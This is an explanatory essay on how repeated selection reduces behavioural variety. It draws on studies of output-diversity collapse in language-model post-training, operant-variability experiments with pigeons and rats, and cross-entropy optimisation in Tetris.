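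If the rare method's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the next eight answers will miss it 51% of the time. When it does appear, it makes up more than its usual share of the eight answers on average, so its probability tends to rise. These gains balance the losses on average, but a method whose probability reaches zero never appears again to be rewarded. If the model started at 0.10 and copied the proportions in each batch exactly, it would eventually use only one method, which would be the common one nine times in ten and the rare one otherwise.

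The speed of this loss depends on the number of answers per round. Let C be the probability that two independent answers use the same method, here 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The chance that they differ is then 1 − C = 0.18. If the model copies the proportions among n answers, the expected chance that two of its answers differ becomes

(1 − C) × (1 − 1/n)

With n = 8, the chance falls by an eighth each round, from 0.18 to about 0.05 after ten rounds. Actual training narrows behaviour more slowly, because it moves the model only part of the way towards each batch and because a method missing from one problem's answers may turn up in another's. Drawing more answers also helps, since with 64 of them the rare method is absent only about 0.1% of the time. Keeping a single winner makes the narrowing worse. If engineers pick one of eight equally good answers, the rare method is missing from that problem's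 training data 90% of the time.

### Where language models lose variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much diversity is lost at each stage. They used Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters (weights), whose developers publish copies from every stage of training. All versions start from the same base model, which has learned only to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant.

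The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. The last stage is reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The RL-Zero versions go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

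The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

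Most of the loss of diversity happened while the models were imitating examples, before reinforcement learning selected among their own answers. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from only two other models. The Instruct model started from Think's fine-tuned version and then learned from a broader set of sources, which typically restored about 40% of the lost diversity. The breadth of the examples seems to matter, although the extra round of training may also have had some effect.

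On average, the reinforcement learning column gives the narrowing view little support, but grade-school mathematics is an important exception. There, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity at this stage. Karouzos and colleagues think that the verifier's reward concentrated probability on the most common correct method. RL-Zero's 93% is also weaker evidence against the view than it looks. Its versions got between 50% and 61% of the same mathematics problems right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Training that barely improved the model's accuracy may not have selected strongly enough to narrow its behaviour much.

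The researchers repeated their measurement on correct answers alone, using six tasks with checkable results, to find out how much of the loss came from removing wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and under 10% on another. The base model had little variety among correct answers to lose. Its correct answers scored 1.7 on an index of how many effectively different answers a set contains, and those of Think and Instruct scored 1.3 to 1.6 on most of these tasks.

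Variety in wording mostly changed differently from variety in meaning. When Think wrote stories, its score for varied wording rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning, however, made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks.

Less variety among correct answers reduces the gain from voting, in which users sample many answers and take the most common one. Karouzos and colleagues compared an RL-Zero version trained on mathematics with Think when its written reasoning was switched off. Each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero version's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 percentage points from voting, while Think gained seven. Switching off the reasoning had not restored Think's variety,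 which suggests that the loss lay in the model's weights.

Training models to follow instructions can reduce variety more in larger models. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features. Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but this generally reversed among the versions trained to follow instructions. These results concern variety in content, since a story has no correct answer and the labels ignored most differences in wording.

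### When fine-tuning restores variety

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It compares models with the people whose answers they were learning to imitate. For each group it measures C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and then divides the model's C by the people's. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the people's. If people split evenly between two options, their C is 0.5. A model that chooses one of those options 90% of the time has a C of 0.82, so the ratio is 1.64.

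Researchers fine-tuned four small models on responses to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had median diversity ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 matches human diversity. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Smaller datasets could move the ratio further from 1. One model that started close to 1 rose to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey before it recovered.

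The surveys measured variety among kinds of answer, since an opinion can't be wrong the way a sum can. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on people's working solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of programs, ignoring comments and variable names. Two models began with more variety than the human programmers and two with less, and all four moved closer to the human level. This test included any valid Python program the models wrote, whether or not it solved the problem, so it did not separate wrong answers from different kinds of correct ones.

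Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a model's variety can depart from that of its source:

|C(model) − C(source)| ≤ √KL

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source to the model. If KL is 0.01 nats, the two values of C can differ by at most 0.1, so a model that imitates its source closely enough must be about as varied as the source. With limited data, chance differences between samples tend to raise C, as in the example of the two methods, but the model's initial tendencies can outweigh this effect and leave the model too varied.

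Springer and colleagues, by contrast, found that more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied. Their controlled test helps to reconcile the two results. They trained models on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the models trained on fewer topics wrote stories with less varied topics. Imitation makes a model's output less varied if the examples are less varied than what it already produces, as in ordinary instruction training, and more varied if the examples are more varied, as the survey answers were for three of the four models.

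When a model is trained on selected answers, the scoring rule determines whether drawing more answers preserves a rare method. If a verifier passes both methods in the earlier example and engineers keep every correct answer, drawing more answers protects the rare method. But if a reward model always scores the rare method slightly lower and engineers keep only the best of eight answers, the rare method is kept only when all eight use it. That happens once in a hundred million sets of eight, and even less often with larger sets.

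## The view that variation itself can be reinforced

If selection on quality tends to lose rare methods, a trainer could try to keep them by also rewarding answers for being different. Psychologists have disagreed about whether reward can work this way. Schwartz concluded from his experiments with pigeons that it can't, because food makes an animal repeat whatever it has just done. Page and Neuringer (1985), in *Variability Is an Operant*, argued that variability is a property of behaviour, like force or speed, and that if food depends on it, animals will learn to vary as much as the food requires.

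### Food for doing something different

In Schwartz's experiment, a fifth peck on either key ended the trial, which penalised random pecking. When Page and Neuringer simulated a random pecker under the same rules, it earned food on 29% of trials, compared with 36% for Schwartz's birds. Page and Neuringer then dropped the limit of four pecks per key and fed pigeons for any sequence of eight pecks that differed from the previous sequence. The birds earned food on more than 90% of trials.

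The limit explains the birds' low earnings better than it explains their repetition. Nergaard and Holth (2020) point out in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* that Page and Neuringer also replicated Schwartz's procedure directly, and that those birds earned less food with the limit than without it but varied their sequences more. Page and Neuringer reasoned that birds without the limit could more easily discover how little variation they needed.

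Stricter requirements produced more variation, up to a point. Under a lag schedule, a sequence earns food only if it differs from each of the last n sequences. As Page and Neuringer raised n from 5 to 25, a growing share of the pigeons' sequences differed from one another, but the share fell slightly when n reached 50.

Their most important comparison tested whether irregular food alone could explain the variation. While a bird had to vary its pecks, a computer recorded which trials ended in food. It later replayed that record to the same bird, giving food on the same trials whatever the bird pecked. The amount and timing of food were the same, but variability was significantly lower during the replay. The pigeons also learned to switch between repeating and varying. When the keys were blue, food followed only one fixed sequence, and when they were red, it followed varied ones. The birds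 repeated on blue and varied on red, and they reversed this when the experimenters swapped the colours.

Sixteen years earlier, Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly (1969) had rewarded two rough-toothed dolphins, which they called porpoises, only for new behaviour. In each session the trainer waited for a movement the animal had not shown before and rewarded it for the rest of the session. Kuczaj and Eskelinen quote Pryor's summary of what the animals had to learn: "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable". The dolphins began to jump, turn and swim in ways nobody had seen in their species. Eventually the movements became so complex that the experimenters had trouble telling them apart.

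In *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, Holth (2012) re-examined the original report of the famous porpoise study and found it doubtful that novelty itself had been reinforced. The study had no control condition in which the same rewards were replayed regardless of behaviour. Whenever an old trick stopped earning rewards, the porpoise also went through extinction, which can itself make behaviour more varied.

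### Machado's percentile schedule for variation

Lag schedules bring back the problem Platt set out to solve, because an animal that varies more also earns more food. Four pecks on two keys can make 16 sequences. If a pigeon's sequence must differ from its last five to earn food, pecking at random would earn food on (15/16)⁵, or 72%, of trials, while always repeating the same sequence would earn none.

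In *Operant Conditioning of Behavioral Variability Using a Percentile Reinforcement Schedule*, Machado (1989) changed how much pigeons had to vary their pecking while keeping the chance of food near 0.3. He scored each four-peck sequence by how much it differed from the bird's recent ones. The criterion for food was the 70th, 50th or 25th percentile of the bird's recent scores, and a fourth condition had no criterion. About 30% of sequences exceed the 70th percentile, so that criterion keeps the chance of food near 0.3 by itself. With more lenient criteria, food can follow only some of the sequences that qualify.

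The table gives mean scores on a scale where random pecking averages 15. It also gives phi, the correlation between meeting the criterion and getting food, calculated with Scott's formula from the intended percentages.

| Criterion | Sequences that qualify | Qualifying sequences fed | Phi | Mean variability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70th percentile | 30% | 100% | 1.00 | 13.9 |
| 50th percentile | 50% | 60% | 0.65 | 13.4 |
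| 25th percentile | 75% | 40% | 0.38 | 9.8 |
| None | 100% | 30% | 0 | 5.1 |

When the chance of food was the same, birds that had to vary scored almost as high as random pecking, and birds that did not have to vary scored about a third as high. The 50th percentile worked nearly as well as the 70th, so the criterion did not need to be very strict. The fall from 13.4 to 9.8 is harder to interpret, because the criterion became more lenient at the same time as the link between variation and food weakened.

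The birds differed more from one another as the requirement weakened, because a strict requirement made them all peck almost randomly and a lenient one let each bird keep more of its own habits. Raising the chance of food from 0.3 to 0.7 had no consistent effect on variability. Stahlman and Blaisdell's pigeons did become more variable when food was scarce, but that meant food on only 4.4% of trials, and their food never depended on variation.

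In pilot work, Machado rewarded repetition instead, and the birds' behaviour became highly stereotyped. So ranking a learner's responses and rewarding the top share can produce either near-random or highly repetitive behaviour, depending on which property the trainer ranks.

### What the animals learn

Neuringer's explanation is that animals have something like an internal random generator, and that reward controls how much they use it. Pigeons seem to treat varying as an option they can choose. In *Choosing to Vary and Repeat*, Neuringer (1992) gave pigeons food for some four-peck sequences that differed from each of the last three and for some that matched one of them. The birds varied more when varying was rewarded more often, roughly as pigeons divide their pecks between two keys according to how often each is rewarded.

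Neuringer also cites evidence that memory interferes with varying. In an experiment by Morris, pigeons had to produce a sequence of four pecks that differed from their last two sequences. They succeeded less than 32% of the time when they could peck freely, but about 75% of the time when the lights went out for two seconds after each peck. Pecking at random would succeed 88% of the time. If the birds had varied by remembering and avoiding recent sequences, the pauses should have made the task harder. Similarly, alcohol disrupts animals that have to repeat a sequence but has little effect on those that have to vary.

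Nergaard and Holth draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. Delay normally weakens the effect of reward, and pauses lengthen the delay between the early pecks and the food. They argue that if variability were an ordinary reinforceable property, pauses should reduce it. They suggest that the pauses stop the four pecks from becoming a single habit, which makes the sequence harder to repeat.

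#### Selection of whatever is rare

Machado's explanation does not require a random generator. Under a rule that favours variation, a sequence the bird has used often stops earning food and weakens, while a rarely used one earns food as soon as it appears and grows stronger. Once that sequence becomes common, it loses its advantage too. The rule therefore keeps pushing the sequences towards equal use, even though food strengthens only particular sequences.

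This kind of selection doesn't always make behaviour unpredictable. When Machado applied it to single pecks, favouring whichever key the pigeon had used less, the birds alternated left and right, which uses both keys equally and is easy to learn. When he applied the rule to pairs of pecks, two of four pigeons pecked randomly. Unpredictable behaviour may appear mainly when the regular pattern that satisfies the rule is too long for the animal to learn.

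In 1997 Machado proposed that the variation in Page and Neuringer's experiments could be a by-product of learning to change keys. In the test, which Barba (2012) describes in *Operant Variability*, pigeons made eight pecks. One group got food if they had changed keys at least once, and a second group if they had changed at least twice. The pigeons could have earned every reward by repeating one sequence, yet their sequences varied substantially. Pigeons that had to produce a sequence different from their last 25 varied only slightly more.

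The number of possible sequences helps explain this. A sequence of eight pecks has seven places where the bird can change keys. There are 35 ways to choose three of those places, and the bird can start on either of the two keys, so 70 sequences contain exactly three changes. A bird that learns to change keys about three times, no matter where in the sequence, will produce many different sequences.

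A four-peck sequence has only three places where a pigeon can change keys, and just six sequences contain exactly one change. Galizio (2014), in *Mechanisms Underlying Reinforced Behavioral Variability*, found that with these shorter sequences, pigeons varied more when food depended on variation than when it depended on changing keys at least once. The difference remained when the same proportion of sequences earned food under both rules, and it also appeared in pigeons with no previous training. Doughty and Galizio (2015), in *Reinforced behavioral variability*, report what appear to be the same experiments and describe the difference as considerable. Key changing may therefore explain much of the variation in eight-peck sequences, but it can't explain all of the variation in shorter ones.

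Doughty and Galizio's suggestion lies between Neuringer's and Machado's. They think pigeons learn something general about pairs of pecks: long runs on one key and constant switching rarely earn food, but a mixture of repeats and switches often does.

#### Extinction of whatever was recent

Nergaard and Holth accept that these schedules make behaviour more variable, but they deny that food reinforces variability directly. In their account, food makes a bird repeat what it has just done. Under a lag schedule, repeating the response earns no food, so it weakens, other responses appear, and one of them earns food. The cycle then starts again with the new response.

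Some evidence of this cycle appears within sessions. In a study by Neuringer, pigeons were more likely to repeat a four-peck sequence right after it had earned food and less likely to repeat it after a failure. Animals also vary less as food approaches. When food came only after four acceptable sequences, the last two varied less than the first two, even though all four had to meet the variability requirement. If food strengthened a tendency to vary, variation should have been greatest close to the food.

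Nergaard and Holth also think the replayed record of rewards was an inadequate control. During the replay, a pigeon could peck the same sequence on every trial and still get food on most of them. Under the lag schedule, by contrast, every sequence stopped earning food as soon as the bird had used it. The comparison rules out irregular food as the cause of the extra variation, but not the selective extinction of recent sequences.

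Some birds vary their sequences with almost no failures, which is a difficulty for their account. In one of Page and Neuringer's sessions, a pigeon earned food on every trial even though each sequence had to differ from its last five. Nergaard and Holth reply that extinction may have produced the variation earlier, when the bird was learning. They also note that pigeons on lenient schedules can settle into a routine. For example, a bird that cycles through six sequences in a fixed order always produces one that differs from its last five. In another experiment, pigeons developed such routines when each sequence had to differ from the previous one or five, but not when it had to differ from the previous ten.

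Reed (2023), in *Effect of signaled reinforcement on response variability*, gave rats a half-second tone with their food, a signal that often helps animals learn what a schedule requires. Sixteen rats made sequences of four presses on two levers, and each sequence had to differ from the last eight to earn food. Half the rats heard the tone with each pellet during the first 40 sessions, and the other half heard it during the next 40. In both phases, the group with the tone varied more. All eight rats that gained the tone halfway through became more variable, but only four of the eight that lost it became less variable. In a later experiment that did not require variation, the tone made sequences less variable.

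If the tone had only strengthened the sequence before it, it should have increased repetition in both cases. The result therefore favours the view that rats learn a general requirement to vary. It doesn't rule out the extinction account, since a tone that accompanies every pellet may also make failures more noticeable.

#### Measuring what was rewarded

Barba objects that most of these studies reward one property and measure another. Lag schedules reward a sequence if it did not occur in the last n trials, but researchers usually report the U value, which is the entropy of all the sequences in a session divided by the maximum possible entropy. A U value of 1 means the animal used every possible sequence equally often, and 0 means it used only one.

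A pigeon can perform perfectly by the schedule's standard and still have a low U value. Suppose each sequence must differ from the last three, and the pigeon manages this by cycling through the same four. It earns food on every trial, but its U value is only log 4/log 16, or 0.5, when there are 16 possible sequences, and 0.25 with eight-peck sequences, of which there are 256. This low value wouldn't show that the pigeon had failed to learn, and a high value might be a side effect, as in Machado's key-changing experiment.

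Barba proposed feeding animals for raising the U value itself, and in 2012 knew of no experiment that had done so. The objection applies less to Machado's percentile experiment than to lag schedules, because Machado fed birds based on the same scores whose average rose.

### Scoring difference in language models

None of these accounts gives a reason to expect selection on quality alone to produce variety. Machado's pigeons varied their behavior least when food did not depend on variation, even though they received just as much food as when it did. The prediction for language models is that rewarding only quality will not preserve variety among good answers, but a score that also rewards difference should.

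Suppose a model gives eight correct answers, seven by a common method and one by a rare one. With GRPO and a right-or-wrong verifier, all eight advantages are zero. If each answer also earns a bonus equal to the share of the other seven that use a different method, the rare answer scores 1 + 7/7 = 2, and each common one scores 1 + 1/7, or about 1.14. The advantages become +2.65 for the rare method and −0.38 for the common one, so training makes the rare method more likely. When each method accounts for four of the eight answers, the bonuses are equal and all eight advantages return to zero. Machado described the same selection of rare forms in pigeons.

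The bonus can also reward mistakes. If seven answers are correct and use the same method, and an eighth is wrong, the wrong answer scores 1 for being different and each correct one scores 1.14. Doubling the bonus would give the wrong answer 2 and each correct one 1.29. An engineer can avoid this by giving the bonus only to correct answers, but that requires a reliable verifier.

Reinforcing variation also requires deciding what counts as different. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) describes DPWriter, a training method for creative writing that makes the model branch at the planning stage and combines a learned quality score with a bonus for varied n-grams, which are short runs of words. Barba's distinction matters in practice here because a model can earn the bonus by telling the same story in different words, just as Machado's pigeons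 earned food for changing keys and became varied only as a side effect. The bonus itself measures wording, though the planning branches may help it influence the plot.

#### Rewarding a group for one success

Training for pass@k encourages variation less directly. It rewards a model when at least one of k answers is correct, without measuring how much the answers differ. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of geometry problem apart. Coordinates solve only the first kind, which makes up 60% of problems, and similar triangles solve only the second. The table compares a model that always uses coordinates with one that picks a method at random for each answer.

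| Policy | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always coordinates | 60% | 60% |
| Either method, with equal probability | 50% | 99.6% |

Rewarding single answers favours the model that always uses coordinates, but rewarding groups of eight favours the one that mixes methods, because the chance that all eight of its answers to a problem use the wrong method is only (1/2)⁸, or one in 256.

This objective preserves variety only where variety raises the chance of success. If both methods solved every problem, a model that used only one would have the same pass@8 as a model that used both, 100%, so the objective would do nothing to preserve the rarer method.

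MaxRL, a recent training method with a similar aim, divides each right-or-wrong reward by the average reward of the group. The only correct answer among ten therefore counts ten times as much as a correct answer in a group where all ten are right. This directs training towards problems the model rarely solves, but it too gives every correct answer in a group the same credit.

#### Asking for different approaches

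Gurung and colleagues built variety into the sampling instead of the reward. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. One method, Verbalized Sampling, has the model list several approaches to a problem with estimated probabilities. The other, GROOT, has it draw up a tree of decisions and choose different paths through it. The model then writes a solution for each approach, reasoning as if it had thought of the approach unprompted. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions and tested it on the original prompts, without any list or tree.

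With four attempts per problem, GROOT solved 155 of 1,833 training problems, compared with 42 for ordinary independent sampling. The next table shows average results on the hard problems in two programming benchmarks that were not used in training. The last column gives pass@64 after further reinforcement learning with MaxRL.

| Fine-tuning data | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@64 after MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
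| None | 0.2% | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Correct answers from 4 independent attempts | 0.2% | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers from 4 GROOT attempts | 1.4% | 15.5% | 18.0% |
| Correct answers from 4 Verbalized Sampling attempts | 1.8% | 17.5% | 16.0% |

Drawing 64 independent attempts with more random word choices raised pass@64 only to 7.9%. Models that learned only from wrong answers that followed different approaches reached 12.8% with GROOT and 14.8% with Verbalized Sampling. The advantage therefore can't come only from having more correct solutions to imitate.

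These results support the claim that quality filtering needs a separate source of variety, but they are weaker evidence that the trained models themselves kept more variety. With Verbalized Sampling, pass@1 rose about ninefold while pass@64 roughly tripled, so much of the gain may come from better typical answers. Learning to write solutions that follow a plan could also have helped, regardless of how varied the plans were.

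The study also did not reward a model for being different. MaxRL came closest. It raised pass@64 when training started from the GROOT model, but lowered it from 17.5% to 16.0% when training started from the Verbalized Sampling model, even though MaxRL aims to improve success over many attempts. Gurung and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning can optimise variety of approach directly, which would be the closest equivalent of Machado's experiment.

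## How far repeated selection carries a learner before progress stops

Most of the experiments so far had a built-in end point. Galbicka and colleagues set a target of 12 presses for their rats, and Therrien and colleagues stopped raising the criterion for people's reaches at 15 degrees. Such experiments can show that selection changes a learner's behavior, but not how far the behavior would change if the requirement kept rising.

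### Pigeons with no upper limit

Researchers at the University of Minho in Portugal removed the upper limit on run length in an exploratory 2007 experiment. Seven pigeons pecked a left key as often as they liked and then finished the run with one peck on a right key. A run earned grain if it beat the 60th percentile of the bird's last 20 or so runs, and otherwise led to a timeout of a few seconds. Four of the birds had worked on other schedules before and trained for more than 90 sessions. The other three were new to experiments and trained for 71 to 85.

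Six of the seven birds came to make longer runs. The three new birds levelled off at a high value, although two of them spent some time on a stricter criterion, the 75th percentile, one because its runs had not lengthened and the other because its runs had lengthened and then shortened again. The experienced birds' averages were less steady. They rose and fell back, more than once for most of the birds, sometimes over many sessions and sometimes from one session to the next.

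As with Galbicka and colleagues' rats, longer runs brought less food per minute. In each of the last five sessions, two of the new birds stopped pecking before the session was due to end, once after only 12 runs. Other birds kept pecking but skipped the left key. In some sessions, up to 70% of a bird's runs consisted of the right-key peck alone, which never earned food after the first 20 sessions. These runs with no left-key pecks came in between runs of 20, 40 or even 50 pecks, not after a gradual decline.

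One experienced pigeon's run length rose and fell within a single session. The bird started with runs of about 20 pecks and lengthened them about two and a half times over the next 30 runs, which cut its rate of food by the same factor. Around the fortieth run, it often made a batch of very short runs. These lowered the criterion, so food became easier to earn, and its runs grew again. Another bird almost tripled its run length during each session and earned food on 68% of its runs instead of 40%, because its earlier, shorter runs set the criterion.

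The researchers then ran five sessions in which food stopped after the first few rewards. No bird completed 100 runs in either of the last two. When the birds did peck the left key, their runs stayed about as long as before. Excluding runs with no left-key pecks, they averaged 21.5 pecks in the first of these sessions and 19.4 in the fifth. The spread of these runs did not change consistently, whereas Schwartz's pigeons had varied their sequences much more once food stopped. Some birds did change how often they began a run. In the last session, one bird completed 97 runs, 81 of them with no left-key pecks, even though each of those 81 brought a five-second timeout.

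### A ceiling set by effort

The researchers designed the experiment to test a model of how a bird's average run length, μ, changes. In the model, the bird draws the length of each run from a bell curve whose standard deviation is proportional to μ, and the outcome then changes μ.

- After a rewarded run longer than μ, the average changes by a − bμ.
- After a rewarded run shorter than μ, it falls by a fixed amount, at least as large as a.
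- After a run without food, it stays the same.

If the criterion is the 60th percentile of the last 19 runs, 60% of runs go unrewarded, about 39% raise the average, and about 1% lower it. The average therefore rises in ever smaller steps towards a ceiling of a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.02, for example, a long rewarded run adds 0.8 pecks to an average of 10, 0.2 to an average of 40, and nothing to an average of 50. The researchers assumed that the ceiling depends on how hungry the bird is, how much food it gets and how hard it has to peck.

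The model fitted the new birds and the steady run lengths after food stopped fairly well. But in the model, average run length can't keep falling while food follows the longest runs, as it did in two of the experienced birds over their last sessions. The model also doesn't produce sudden swings or runs of zero. The researchers concluded that the pigeons responded both to the better chance of food after each longer run and to the falling overall rate of food, which the model left out.

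A lack of variation probably did not stop these birds from improving. In pigeons that have mastered such a task, the spread of run lengths grows roughly in proportion to the average. Suppose the standard deviation is always a fifth of the average, and each round moves the average to that of the longest 40% of runs. That is an increase of 0.97 standard deviations, which multiplies the average by about 1.19 each round, so ten pecks become 12, then 14, and 58 after ten rounds. Only the effort of pecking would stop such a learner. If a language model stops improving, lost variation is a more likely cause.

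### When a learner copies its winners

The simplest learner that can run out of variation produces scores that follow a bell curve. In each round a trainer keeps the top share w of its responses, fits a new bell curve to them, and draws the next round's responses from that curve. Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf, in *An Analysis of Iterated Density Estimation and Sampling in the UMDAc Algorithm*, developed early theory about this cycle. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SN-EDA*, give formulas for one round, assuming an unlimited supply of responses and a score that rises steadily in one direction. Let z be the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The mean then moves up by λ standard deviations, and a fraction c of the variance remains:

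λ = φ(z)/w

c = 1 + zλ − λ²

If the trainer keeps the top 10%, z is 1.28, λ is 1.755 and c is 0.169. The new standard deviation is √0.169, or 41%, of the old one. The second round is just as strict, but it works on a narrower curve, so the mean moves only 1.755 × 0.41 = 0.72 of the original standard deviations. The third round adds 0.30 and the fourth 0.12. The total is

λ + λ√c + λc + … = λ/(1 − √c)

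which here is 1.755/0.589, or 2.98.

| Share kept | Shift in the first round | Spread left after one round | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 60% | 2.0 |
| 35% | 1.06 | 54% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 41% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 31% | 3.9 |

Stricter selection carries the learner modestly further, even though it removes more of the spread each round. The stopping points are quite close to where the learner started. About one in 700 of its original responses was more than 2.98 standard deviations above their mean, and the best of 400 original responses would, on average, match what the learner achieves after endless rounds.

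*Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) proves a related result for learners that follow the slope of a score instead of ranking responses. The mean can stop short of the best value if the variance shrinks so fast that its sum over all rounds is finite. In the top-10% example, that sum is only 1.2 times the starting variance.

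#### Copying the winners exactly

Progress stops early partly because the learner fits a bell curve to the winning responses. Their distribution is lopsided, with many just above the cut-off and a long tail of better ones. A bell curve is symmetrical, so it cuts that tail short, and the next round contains fewer outstanding responses.

A learner that copied its winning answers exactly, including the rare ones in the tail, would keep improving. If a share F of the original answers falls below a given score, the share among best-of-N winners is F^N. After a second round of copying and selection, it is (F^N)^N, or F^(N²). After r rounds it is F^(N^r), so the learner's ordinary answers are as good as the winners of a single best-of-N^r draw from the original. For example, three rounds of best-of-10 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,000.

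The table compares the two learners, in units of the original standard deviation.

| Round | Bell curve refitted to the top 10%: mean | Spread | Exact copy of best-of-10: mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.41 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.17 | 2.51 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 0.07 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 0.03 | 3.85 | 0.30 |

The exact copier starts more slowly but is ahead by the second round. Its gains shrink from 1.54 in the first round to 0.61 in the fourth but never reach zero. After four rounds, it also has about ten times as much spread left to select from. In practice, the original learner's supply of answers limits progress, because round four depends on answers that learner gave about once in 10,000 attempts.

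Zhang and colleagues restored part of the tail by drawing responses from a lopsided curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the ordinary bell curve. When the top 35% of responses are kept, this increases the total distance the learner moves before progress stops from 2.28 to 4.12 standard deviations. In tests on 24 mathematical functions, the lopsided curve did significantly better than the bell curve in five of six settings, but worse than methods that also widen the curve.

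### Tetris players that settled too early

Engineers met this problem in the cross-entropy method, an optimisation technique that repeats the same cycle of sampling, selecting and refitting. Szita and Lőrincz (2006), in *Learning Tetris using the noisy cross-entropy method*, used it to train a program that chose moves by scoring the resulting board, with 21 adjustable weights for features such as column heights and holes. In each round they drew 100 sets of weights, played one game with each, and fitted new bell curves to the best ten. They compared this basic version with two that added variance, or noise, after each round.

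Their best program cleared an average of 350,000 rows per game, but they ran each version only once. In *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, Thiery and Scherrer (2009) ran each version ten times.

| Variance added after each round | Rows per game at the end, across ten runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100 to 3,000 |
| Constant | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Shrinking to zero | 5,000 to 250,000 |

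Without added variance, scores stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Shrinking noise produced the best single program, but constant noise was more reliable.

To see why adding constant noise works, suppose only one weight matters and the score rises steadily with it. Szita and Lőrincz started each weight with a variance of 100, a standard deviation of 10, so without noise the mean could travel about 30 units in total. Their constant noise added 4 to the variance each round. The variance then settles where the addition balances the loss, at 4/(1 − 0.169), or 4.8. With the resulting standard deviation of 2.2, the mean can move almost 4 units in every later round.

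Chance removes variation here too, just as it can remove a language model's rare methods. If each round selects ten winners, the fitted variance of a weight falls by a tenth per round on average, even if the weight doesn't affect the score.

Later work found the same early stop and also remedied it by adding noise. In *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the method kept 50 of 500 candidates per round. It settled on an inferior policy without noise, but reached the best one from all three starting points with constant noise. *CEM-RL* (2018) also adds variance, and it has a second remedy in measuring the winners' spread around the old mean instead of their own. If the score rises steadily and half the candidates survive, the measured variance doesn't shrink, because the upper half of a bell curve lies, on average, as far from the centre as the lower half. The mean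 can then move 0.8 standard deviations in every round.

Extra variation is a drawback when a task demands precision. In billiards, an error of one or two degrees can ruin a shot. Kim, Kirjonen and Hämäläinen (2022), in *Learning High-Risk High-Precision Motion Control*, tried a standard algorithm that rewards randomness, but its shots stayed too scattered. Their own method trains only on the best shots, or elite samples, but preserves variety in other ways. It stores shots from earlier rounds so that rare successes aren't lost, and it encourages the program to explore different strategies before committing to the most successful ones. The program learned several precise shots for the same position of the balls. However, stored shots can also keep a learner on old solutions that are good but not the best.

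Noise can't give a learner abilities it has no means of expressing. Thiery and Scherrer eventually averaged 35 million rows per game of Tetris by describing the board with better features, far more than noise alone had ever achieved with the original 21 weights.

### Whether trained language models outgrow their base models

A base model's pass@k gives a natural yardstick for how far selection has carried a language model. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability p, and training copies the winners of best-of-N selection exactly for r rounds, using a reliable verifier. The trained model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt is then

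1 − (1 − p)^(N^r)

which is the base model's pass@k with k = N^r. Two perfect rounds of best-of-16 would therefore make the trained model as good in one attempt as the base model is in 256. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts would have a success rate of 23% after two rounds and 98% after three.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the training used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than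 its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

The gap appeared during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues also tried six training algorithms, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. By the measure above, all six fell well short of what two perfect rounds of best-of-16 would achieve.

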